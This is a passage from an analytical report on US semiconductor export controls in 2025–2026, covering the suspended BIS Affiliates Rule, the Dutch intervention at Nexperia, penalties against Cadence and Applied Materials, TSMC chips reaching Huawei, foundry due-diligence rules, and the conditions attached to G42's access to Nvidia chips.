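In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension to the same date. Its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason and defers the public comments on the rule to a later rulemaking. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) emphasizes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so it will return automatically unless BIS acts again. This was still the case on 23 November, when Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) appeared.

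Lawyers disagree about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that they must still follow Red Flag 29. That advice seems mistaken, because the suspension covers the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. Exporters still have their older duties, including the duty not to supply a front company.

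### Is the rule worth its costs?

The case for the rule is strong in principle. A listing is meant to keep American technology from a company that officials think is dangerous, but under the old standard the company could often get around it just by registering a subsidiary.

The rule's benefits and burden are harder to estimate. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. It assumes about half an hour for an application and 15 hours for an appeal, which makes roughly 645 hours of paperwork a year for all exporters combined. These figures leave out the main burden, which is finding out who owns each foreign customer, including the great majority that have no listed owner. Large companies already pay for ownership data. ArentFox Schiff hoped that BIS would accept an internet search from smaller exporters that cannot afford it.

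The low estimate might also mean that BIS expected most sellers to drop affected customers instead of applying for licenses. That would fit with how rarely it licenses sales to listed companies. If sellers did drop these customers, the rule would be more effective at denying goods to listed groups, but more costly for firms that do harmless business with those groups' subsidiaries.

The rule's six weeks in force provide almost no evidence either way. The federal government was short of appropriations for most of that time, and Davis Polk noted that this had halted most of BIS's licensing. Exporters to many allied countries also had a temporary exemption of about two months, longer than the rule was in force.

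One drawback of using the rule as a bargaining chip is that in November 2025 BIS returned to the old standard, which it had said in September did not protect national security well enough. This may still have been a reasonable trade, since American factories, including arms makers, depend heavily on Chinese rare earths. If China's general licences undo some controls dating from 2023, as Squire Patton Boggs believes, the United States got back more than it had lost in October. But China can withdraw those licences as easily as BIS can end its suspension of the rule.

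Meanwhile, listed companies will have had fourteen months' warning to bring their stakes below half. Beijing also has reason to think it can get an American export control suspended by restricting something American factories need. That could weaken later controls, including more important ones.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors for cars and consumer electronics. It was once part of the Dutch company NXP. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company founded by Zhang Xuezheng, took it over in 2019, and Zhang became Nexperia's chief executive.

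BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia was legally distinct from Wingtech, so it could keep buying American goods. The Affiliates Rule ended that access on 29 September 2025 because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia. The exemption for allied countries let American suppliers keep selling to Nexperia in the Netherlands for about two months, but it did not cover Nexperia's plant in China.

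On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952, to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions for a year. Ordinary production could continue. Unlike the American Treasury with General Aniline and Film, the government did not take the company's shares. It said it wanted to keep Nexperia from moving operations to China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

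At the same time, some of Nexperia's own managers complained to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court for disputes within companies, that Zhang had a conflict of interest. Among other things, they said he had pushed Nexperia to order more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai company he controlled. The court suspended him on 1 October. A week later it appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and a custodian to manage nearly all of Wingtech's shares. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but no longer controlled it. This was much like the Fruehauf case, in which a French court overrode the majority shareholders and put an administrator in charge.

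The American rule may have influenced the Dutch decision. The Enterprise Chamber's October ruling described a meeting in June 2025 at which American officials told Dutch diplomats that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption from the coming restrictions. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The timing makes it hard to believe that the rule played no part, but the complaint about the wafers would have been serious without it. The prospect of restrictions probably made an existing dispute more urgent.

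The meeting also suggests that control matters in practice, even though the rule tests only ownership. Replacing Zhang would not have changed Wingtech's shareholding. If American officials were willing to exempt Nexperia on that condition, they would have been using ownership to apply the rule broadly and then considering control when granting exemptions.

### China's export ban and the break inside the company

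China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging, mainly at a plant in Dongguan. The parts often cost only a few cents each, but a carmaker can't finish a car without them, and testing and approving a replacement takes time. Carmakers in several countries ran short within weeks.

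Both governments relied on the kinds of authority that the United States uses in its own export controls. The Dutch had jurisdiction over a company incorporated in the Netherlands, and China had jurisdiction over goods leaving its territory, but neither government could compel the whole company to act.

In October Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff to follow only its local managers and said they could refuse orders from outside. Late that month the head office in Nijmegen stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the local managers had not met their payment terms. The Chinese unit then looked for wafers from Chinese suppliers.

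The Dutch parent company still held its shares in the Chinese subsidiary, which would normally have let it control the subsidiary by appointing its directors. But it would have needed Chinese officials or courts to enforce its rights, and the Chinese government opposed it. Ford's head office had been in a similar position after a German court appointed a custodian for Ford-Werke. In Nexperia's case, the local managers also had the backing of Wingtech, which owned the whole group.

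After Trump and Xi met, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and on 19 November 2025 Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. The shortages eased. Wingtech still did not regain control of Nexperia, because the Enterprise Chamber's measures were separate from the minister's order. In February 2026 the court kept those measures in place and ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run under Zhang.

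### Rival courts

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reports that by the beginning of September a Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* quotes Nexperia's assurance that daily operations would not suffer.

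On 2 November Wingtech received an order from a court in Dongguan that barred six parties from selling, transferring or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or disposing of certain patents and other assets. The next day Nexperia announced that it was suing Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units in Amsterdam. By Wingtech's account, Nexperia wants $2 billion and accuses the defendants of breaking internal agreements and building a separate supply chain in China to compete with it. Wingtech rejects the claims and says it has not been formally served with the lawsuit.

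On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber granted further provisional measures that Nexperia had requested. *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that they require Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech plans to appeal. It calls the ruling an anti-suit injunction, an order that stops someone from suing in another country's courts, and argues that the ruling has no effect in China. It has also warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court orders could be liable under Chinese law.

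Wingtech is probably right that a Chinese court would not enforce the Dutch order. But the Dutch court doesn't need Chinese help as long as Wingtech has property in the Netherlands, and its most valuable property there is Nexperia. The Chinese orders work the same way against Nexperia's assets in China. Wingtech's investors seem to take the Dutch ruling seriously. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares fell 8.6 percent on 16 November and had lost over 70 percent of their value since the start of the year.

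### What each side says

The Dutch government says it intervened as an emergency measure to keep a supply of chips and know-how in Europe. It does not claim that Nexperia broke an export law, and Nexperia's chips are much simpler than the advanced ones that American controls mostly target. The government's case therefore depends on how badly losing the factories would hurt Europe and whether Zhang was really about to move them. A court suspended him after managers at the company complained, which gives some support to the claim that he was, though the court acted on provisional evidence.

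Wingtech says the Dutch are taking its investment because it is Chinese. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that the company told the Shanghai stock exchange that the court-appointed managers' conduct was expropriation in all but name. Wingtech still has legal title to the shares, so the word overstates what has happened so far. It would be more accurate if the managers diluted Wingtech's stake against its will.

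Beijing blames the Dutch government for interfering in a private company and causing the chip shortage. In July 2026 it was still urging the Netherlands to keep the supply chain stable. The complaint about interference is understandable, but China's own export ban directly caused the shortage. It is also awkward for China to object to a state overriding shareholders, given how much power the Chinese state has over companies at home.

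### Ownership after a settlement

According to Wingtech, the managers proposed a settlement in which it would keep the Chinese operations and a minority stake in everything else, with outside investors taking the majority. Wingtech refused. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers deny planning to split the company but are asking investors about buying either a majority or a minority stake.

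The size of the stake sold makes a large difference under the Affiliates Rule. If the rule returns on schedule and nothing else changes, it will probably cover Nexperia again, because the court took away Wingtech's control but not its ownership. Suppliers would then need licences to sell American goods to a Dutch company that is suing its listed owner. Selling 30 percent would not help, since Wingtech would still have 70 percent. Selling a majority would take the European business out of the rule, though Wingtech's remaining shares would be a red flag and the Chinese business would still be covered. The Dongguan order forbids this kind of sale, and an investor with factories or customers in China would have to consider carefully whether to ignore it.

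## TSMC, Cadence and Applied Materials: violations through contractors and foreign units

TSMC, Cadence and Applied Materials ran into trouble over who received their products, whereas Nexperia came under American restrictions because of who owned it. Each of the three supplied a Chinese organisation on the Entity List, TSMC through a design firm that placed orders in Taiwan, Cadence through a sales subsidiary in China, and Applied Materials through a factory in South Korea. The two American companies have paid large penalties, but TSMC apparently has not.

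### A TSMC chip in a Huawei processor

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a maker of chips that other companies design. Huawei was one of its biggest customers until September 2020, when a new version of the foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off from foundries that use American equipment. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart and analyses them, found a TSMC chip in the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor. Engineers can often identify a chip's maker from the size and shape of its transistors and wiring, which differ between foundries. The discovery did not prove a violation, because TSMC had lawfully made earlier Ascend chips and Huawei had stockpiled chips before the ban. TechInsights alerted TSMC, and according to Reuters, the chip matched one that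 TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments what had happened. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Reuters reported that in November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter restricting its shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS can use such an "is-informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

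Estimates of how many chips Huawei got this way vary. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at more than two million, citing government officials. TSMC has not published its own figures, so outsiders can't easily check either estimate. Both count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a processor. The later Ascend 910C uses two main dies, so three million would make at most 1.5 million processors, and fewer after losses in packaging.

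In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more. BIS can generally fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million of chips, or about $170 per die using Heim's count of the dies. There seems to have been no penalty since.

The legal case against TSMC may also be harder to make than the cases against the American companies. The version of the foreign direct product rule that covers Huawei applies only if the maker knows that Huawei is involved. TSMC could say that it was dealing with Sophgo, which wasn't on the Entity List at the time. American officials could reply that the EAR define knowledge broadly, and that an order for a large AI chip from a little-known Chinese firm was warning enough. They could also argue that the chip was too powerful to send to any Chinese customer without a licence.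 Heim thought TSMC should not have made a chip like this for any company based in China.

### Cadence and the university in Changsha

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells electronic design automation tools, the software and equipment that engineers use to design and test chips. Its Chinese subsidiary had a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), another name for the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which answers to China's top military body. According to the Department of Justice, BIS put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because it was using American parts in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

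Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing to say that sales to NUDT would need licences. Cadence China kept supplying the university for more than five years without a licence. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), in which Cadence admitted the facts, counts 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million. The exports included 22 equipment loans, and the dollar total combines their market value with sales revenue. The department's web page on the case, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), gives the number as 59.

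CSCC did little to hide NUDT's involvement. Its purchase orders gave other addresses, but Cadence China's technicians installed the equipment on NUDT's campus, a military facility with strict security rules. Sales staff emailed software licence keys to NUDT personnel at their university addresses, and some contracts named NUDT as the customer.

The plea agreement describes four employees without naming them. One, a regional sales director, wrote in a presentation for a March 2016 sales meeting that the Commerce Department had "embargoed" NUDT. The meeting's attendees included the sales executive who handled the CSCC account and a corporate vice president who oversaw Asia Pacific sales from a Cadence subsidiary in Singapore. Two months later, the sales executive told the vice president and another manager that the "recent embargo" had upset the "school's" plans to buy from Cadence. The vice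 president met the head of CSCC many times and exchanged emails that used the names CSCC and NUDT interchangeably.

Some of the Chinese staff hid the connection from colleagues elsewhere, including export compliance staff, partly because some of them earned commission on these sales. But Cadence's customer support databases listed NUDT professors, with their university email addresses, as the contacts for CSCC. Searching those databases for the university's email domain would probably have exposed the arrangement. Until 2019, the whole company had only one export control officer.

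Cadence ended its business with CSCC in September 2020 because of CSCC's link to NUDT, then agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence had checked that Phytium was legally distinct from NUDT, so the university's listing did not cover it. But by October 2020 Cadence knew that CSCC had passed its earlier purchases to NUDT, and the EAR forbid a company to keep dealing in goods it knows were exported illegally. Cadence nevertheless transferred software and design technology to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. It stopped doing business with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before BIS listed that company too.

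### What Cadence paid

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Under the agreement, the maximum fine was twice the gain from the offence, or about $90.6 million. The parties settled on $72.5 million, 20 percent less, because Cadence had cooperated and taken steps to fix its compliance. Cadence also agreed to forfeit the $45.3 million gain and spend three years on probation.

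BIS (2025) imposed a separate penalty of $95 million. These sums add up to about $213 million, but the Justice Department gives the combined total as a little over $140.6 million because the agencies counted some of the same money toward both penalties. The plea agreement credits $24.8 million of the BIS payment against the criminal fine, and the remaining difference of about $47 million presumably reflects a similar credit from BIS. Cadence therefore paid about three times the value of what it had delivered.

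The parent company pleaded guilty and accepted responsibility for the acts of its employees and agents, including those in China, even though most of the conduct took place in its Chinese subsidiary. Toshiba Corporation, by contrast, lost its American government contracts but never accepted guilt for Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union.

### Applied Materials' second assembly line

Applied Materials, also Californian, makes equipment for chip factories, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. A subsidiary builds the main parts of the implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion.

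In spring 2020, Applied Materials' trade compliance group began planning for possible US restrictions on sales to SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the group's solution, a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would build part of each machine and ship it with the remaining parts to the company's Korean subsidiary, which would finish and test the machine and send it to China. Some modules were only stored in South Korea before going on to China.

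On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter that required a licence for many sales to SMIC, including sales of ion implanters. The next day a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, which extended the licence requirement to all items subject to the EAR. The first dual-build machine reached SMIC in March 2021, and 53 more had arrived by June 2022.

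The company's lawyers and compliance staff believed that finishing the machines in South Korea made them Korean products, so they didn't regard this as smuggling. A foreign-made machine generally falls outside the EAR if no more than 25 percent of its value comes from controlled American parts and the foreign direct product rule doesn't apply. Applied Materials decided whether a machine counted as foreign-made using a test called "substantial transformation", which focused heavily on the hours of labour done in South Korea. Its computer system blocked shipments to SMIC automatically, and staff overrode the block if a machine passed the test.

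Substantial transformation is a customs concept, used for example to decide which tariff applies to an import, and it doesn't appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines had been American all along, because production had begun in the United States in response to SMIC's orders and nearly all the parts came from Gloucester. The 25 percent threshold covers only foreign-made goods, so it didn't apply.

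BIS seems to be right on these facts, but its order doesn't say exactly what a company would have to do abroad to make a product foreign. BIS relied on three facts together: the machines were for one listed customer, Gloucester had already started building them, and South Korea contributed few or no parts. A company that made a standard product in South Korea for many customers, using a mix of Korean, Japanese and American parts, would have a much stronger case.

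While it ramped up the Korean process, Applied Materials was applying for licences to ship the same equipment directly from Gloucester to SMIC, which also weakens its position. Between 2020 and 2022 it applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries. This means the company knew BIS wanted to review these sales and chose a route that avoided the review, although on a generous reading it was trying to follow the rules and thought it had found a lawful alternative. It was in a hurry because of competition. In January 2021 a manager warned in an internal message that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door".

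### How BIS calculated the maximum penalty

BIS charged Applied Materials over 54 completed shipments worth $118,450,150 and two attempted ones worth $3.9 million each, in November 2020 and July 2022. The penalty was $252,500,300, twice the combined value of $126,250,150, which BIS described as the legal maximum. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

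Civil liability is strict, so Applied Materials could face a large penalty even though the order treats the violations as the result of a "misunderstanding". A criminal conviction requires proof that the company knew it was breaking the law, which could explain why prosecutors took no action. Applied Materials' staff had written down a mistaken legal theory for why their sales were allowed. Cadence's staff, by contrast, had written down that sales to NUDT were forbidden. Applied Materials said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had both closed their investigations, according to TrendForce, a market research firm citing Reuters.

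The fine was probably affordable, at about 1 percent of Applied Materials' $25.8 billion revenue in its 2022 financial year. The company had estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. If the Korean shipments helped to keep SMIC as a customer, they may have been profitable even after the penalty.

The order's threat to the company's other business is more serious. BIS imposed a three-year ban on its export privileges but suspended it as long as the company pays the fine and completes the audits on time. About 90 percent of Applied Materials' revenue came from outside the United States in the period the order covers, so activating the ban would severely damage the company. It would also hurt foreign chipmakers that depend on its machines, including those in allied countries, so BIS would probably be reluctant to activate the ban over anything minor.

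### How officials found out, and how long it took

The teardown is the only one of the three discoveries publicly documented in any detail. TSMC reported the problem only after an outside laboratory had found it. Such a self-report can still be valuable, because only TSMC knew which customer had ordered the chip.

Cadence told its investors that BIS had subpoenaed it in February 2021, the month its transfers to Phytium ended. Applied Materials disclosed a subpoena from federal prosecutors in Massachusetts in 2022, the year of its last attempted shipment. It is less clear what first made officials suspicious of either company. Neither seems to have received a discount for reporting itself. Cadence's discount was for cooperation and remediation, and Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty.

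A subpoena was well suited to both cases because the companies had kept the evidence and American investigators could demand it from the parent companies in California. Ford's letters to Paris had come out of its Dearborn files in much the same way. Customs records would have shown Applied Materials' shipments to South Korea, but Korea was an ordinary destination for chipmaking equipment, and the facility there also refurbished implanters for other customers.

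The cases took years to resolve. Cadence pleaded guilty more than ten years after NUDT's listing and nearly five years after it had dropped CSCC as a customer. BIS settled with Applied Materials in early 2026, almost five years after the first dual-build shipment and long after SMIC had received the machines. In the Toshiba case, Japanese prosecutors ran out of time to charge the main offence. Cadence agreed in its plea deal that the charges were within the time limit and gave up its right to argue otherwise.

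No individual paid anything under either settlement. Cadence fired a sales manager in February 2021 but did not fire the more junior sales executive on the CSCC account until September 2024. The regional director left in September 2021. BIS says that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' shipments no longer work there, though it's unclear how many of them the company dismissed. Shareholders bore the cost in both cases, including people who bought their shares long after the violations ended. BIS's order names both Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary, but because the subsidiary is wholly owned, it makes little difference to shareholders which company pays.

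### The January 2025 presumption

The penalties against Cadence and Applied Materials were for sales that had already happened. After the Sophgo discovery, BIS wanted foundries to stop such orders before making the chips. But a foundry often depends on its customer to say how powerful a chip is. Its contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design files, and a chip's performance can be hard to work out from the design anyway.

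In October 2023, BIS introduced a warning sign for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. BIS (2025) concluded that this was inadequate because some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence, and a customer could order a die just below the transistor limit and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

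The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. If one of them wants to ship a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, the law presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The company must get whatever licence a restricted chip would need, unless it can overcome the presumption. This broad category includes the processors in many phones and laptops.

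The simplest way is to show that the chip's designer is trustworthy. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and vets applications from others. It also created a temporary category of "authorized" designers for companies that are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Foundries must collect a form about each authorized designer and report its restricted chips to BIS every quarter. One question on the form is whether anyone in the transaction seems to be overpaying, and an unexplained "yes" is a warning sign.

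The foundry could also overcome the presumption with a certification that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry could certify this itself if it packaged the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries. One of 24 approved packaging companies could also certify it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

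The count is an estimate based on the die's area and the density of the manufacturing process, both of which the foundry knows. If a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as having 27 billion, even if the designer used fewer. If a packaging company puts two of these dies into one product, the total is 54 billion and the product fails the test. This stops customers from evading the limit by ordering small dies and combining them later, as long as the packaging company is honest.

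The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. A Chinese company can't be an approved or authorised designer, and a die the size of the Ascend 910B's, made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, would be well over the limit, so TSMC would have needed a licence however Sophgo described the chip. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 375 extra licence applications a year.

### What changed in November 2026

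The 2026 rule that restricts renting computing power also removed the transistor-counting routes for many designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries can no longer use them if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent in, China or various other countries of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised instead. Chinese companies are ineligible for either status, so a foundry now seems to need a licence to make even a small phone processor for a Chinese designer if it uses a 16-nanometre or better process.

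BIS checks the designer's location separately from its parent's, so a Singaporean subsidiary of an American company can fail the test because it is in Singapore, and a Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company can fail because its parent is Chinese.

Foundries now also need a licence to send a restricted data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide reach, so BIS needed a new provision to keep that reach when it was deleting the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't be authorised, because Israel isn't a qualifying country, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

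The authorised status of chip designers in Taiwan and allied countries was originally due to become temporary after 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from the day it applies for approval. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, an honest Taiwanese start-up could need a licence for its first AI chip.

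The presumption catches false technical claims much better than false claims about ownership. A Chinese group could back a designer in Taiwan through nominees, and the foundry would have to spot this from the vetting form and whatever records it could find. BIS approval should be harder to get by deception, because officials from several departments review each application and can draw on intelligence that a foundry doesn't have. That is a reasonable argument for ending the temporary category, even though doing so will also burden honest designers.

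## G42 and Microsoft: keeping a foreign partner under conditions

BIS penalised Cadence and Applied Materials years after their sales, but with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the American government tried to set conditions before most of the advanced chips arrived. G42 runs data centres and cloud services, and its subsidiaries' work ranges from spacecraft to a national genome project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, so the American government could hardly punish the company without offending the Emirati state.

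### What worried Washington

G42 had bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei and had invested in Chinese companies. Both facts seem undisputed, but the more serious claims come mostly from anonymous officials.

In November 2023 The New York Times, citing officials, reported that the CIA had written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. According to Fortune (2023), the newspaper also reported an official warning that G42 may have been used to access advanced AI technology and, through donated COVID tests, Americans' genetic information. The Decoder notes that the CIA's conclusions about Xiao are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency accused him of anything. American officials also raised the possibility of sanctions.

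Xiao replied at a conference in Abu Dhabi that month, saying of G42's data-centre link to the United States, "We make sure there is no leakage of sensitive information". He accepted responsibility for any data that Americans shared, but his reply did not address the worry about technology.

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a longer account of the intelligence. According to a Russian-language summary by NEWSru.co.il, Xiao had previously run a unit of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that built mass-surveillance systems, and G42 staff had been in contact with Chinese state companies. il Giornale's *L'uomo della CIA e la missione nel Golfo* reports that intercepts and secret reports described a possible Chinese attempt to get American technology through G42.

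The most serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei, which gave it to the Chinese military. The Financial Times reported this, but FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is generally hawkish on China, calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite reports that American intelligence caught G42 supplying technology that improved China's missiles. Their account probably draws on the same reporting, in which case it is not independent confirmation.

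### What G42 gave up

In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer of more than two decades, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust G42. Emirati officials also learned from him what Washington wanted, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal report. American officials were then considering a trade blacklist. When intelligence showed that Huawei equipment was still in use, or that G42 was dealing with Chinese state companies, Gannon hinted at the problem so that G42 could fix it.

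These hints probably got Chinese equipment out faster than a formal complaint would have. But G42 learned from each hint what American intelligence could see, which would have helped the company hide things if it wanted to. Gannon's critics in the government said he had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook signs of continuing Chinese ties. He left the CIA in 2025 but kept visiting the UAE and introducing American businesspeople to its officials.

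As a first step, Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei. The company later said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and had let the American side check its data centres and staff.

G42 also promised American lawmakers that it would sell its holdings in Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The Senate staff cite reporting that suggests G42 instead moved the holdings to a new investment firm. If the same people control both firms, the move changed little about who benefits from the investments, although it might still have separated G42's engineers from the Chinese companies. An inspector can confirm that a Huawei server has been removed by looking at the rack, but would need the new firm's ownership records and contracts to judge whether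 G42 gave up the holdings.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft describes it as a binding agreement between itself and G42, developed in close consultation with the American and UAE governments. But Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit, Core42, has said that the UAE signed it, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). If the UAE did sign, the American government could hold it to its promises, whereas enforcing a private contract would normally be up to Microsoft. Microsoft's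 description is more specific and probably more accurate, though the two governments made a separate technology deal in May 2025.

Neither the companies nor the governments appear to have published the agreement, so the public knows only its general aims:

- **Access:** Microsoft executives said that it has safeguards to protect the company's technology and keep Chinese entities from using it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*.
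- **Customer checks:** Both companies promised to obey American and international trade and security laws. Microsoft's announcement does not explain how G42 must check its customers, or how far up a chain of ownership it has to look.
- **Audit:** G42 says that it accepted American checks. It is not clear who may inspect, how often, or whether they can come without notice.
- **Model weights:** Smith told Reuters that a second phase could include exporting weights. He gave no firm timeline, and said that the Commerce Department would have to approve. A senior Republican congressman warned that the transfers could endanger national security. BIS has since deleted its own control on weights, so their protection in Abu Dhabi would depend largely on the contract and on any conditions attached to the chips.

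G42 has been more open about its security system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Al Kaissi says came out of the assurance agreement. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes locked-down data centres built only with Western hardware. The servers use encryption and are physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach them by breaking into a camera.

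Semafor traces this work partly to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American technology companies to hand over data for criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. The UAE saw this law, and similar Chinese ones, as a threat to its control over its data. G42 therefore designed its security partly to keep foreign governments out, and now has to use it to reassure the American government.

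These measures should make it harder to steal chips or break into servers, but they do little to stop a customer who signs up under a false name. To catch that customer, G42 would need good checks on who its customers are and who owns them, and the public knows less about those checks than about any other part of the arrangement.

### From licences to an exemption

G42 received some licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration, but had to negotiate again after President Trump dropped Biden's export rules. During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two countries announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That October the United States approved chips for projects in the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle.

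The following month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then its most advanced product. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but people familiar with the approvals would not tell Bloomberg what they were. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that the first Nvidia shipments had arrived.

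BIS went much further in July 2026, when *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies. The rule let Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still needed one, including state-owned companies and government contractors that BIS had not approved by name.

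BIS's reasons were mostly about the UAE as an ally, including its help in the American war against Iran, its trade with the United States and over $1 trillion of investment there. BIS also praised the country's export controls but did not cite any inspection of G42.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no formal role. Leaving them out could make approval faster, but it removes two agencies that might object.

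The November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns rented computing power, kept this arrangement. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), most transfers of advanced chips to or within the UAE need a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the final recipient and all the end users are on the preapproved list. A university in Dubai that wanted its own AI servers would therefore have to apply but could expect approval. G42 would not have to apply unless it was passing the chips on to an unlisted company.

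The UAE requirement changes little in practice, though Holland & Knight counts it as new. In July BIS had relied partly on a worldwide licence requirement that it was enforcing only for certain countries and buyers. When BIS deleted that requirement in November, it had to name the UAE to keep the same controls.

The exemption doesn't free G42 from the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which applies even to chips it bought without a licence.

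### Becoming a US company

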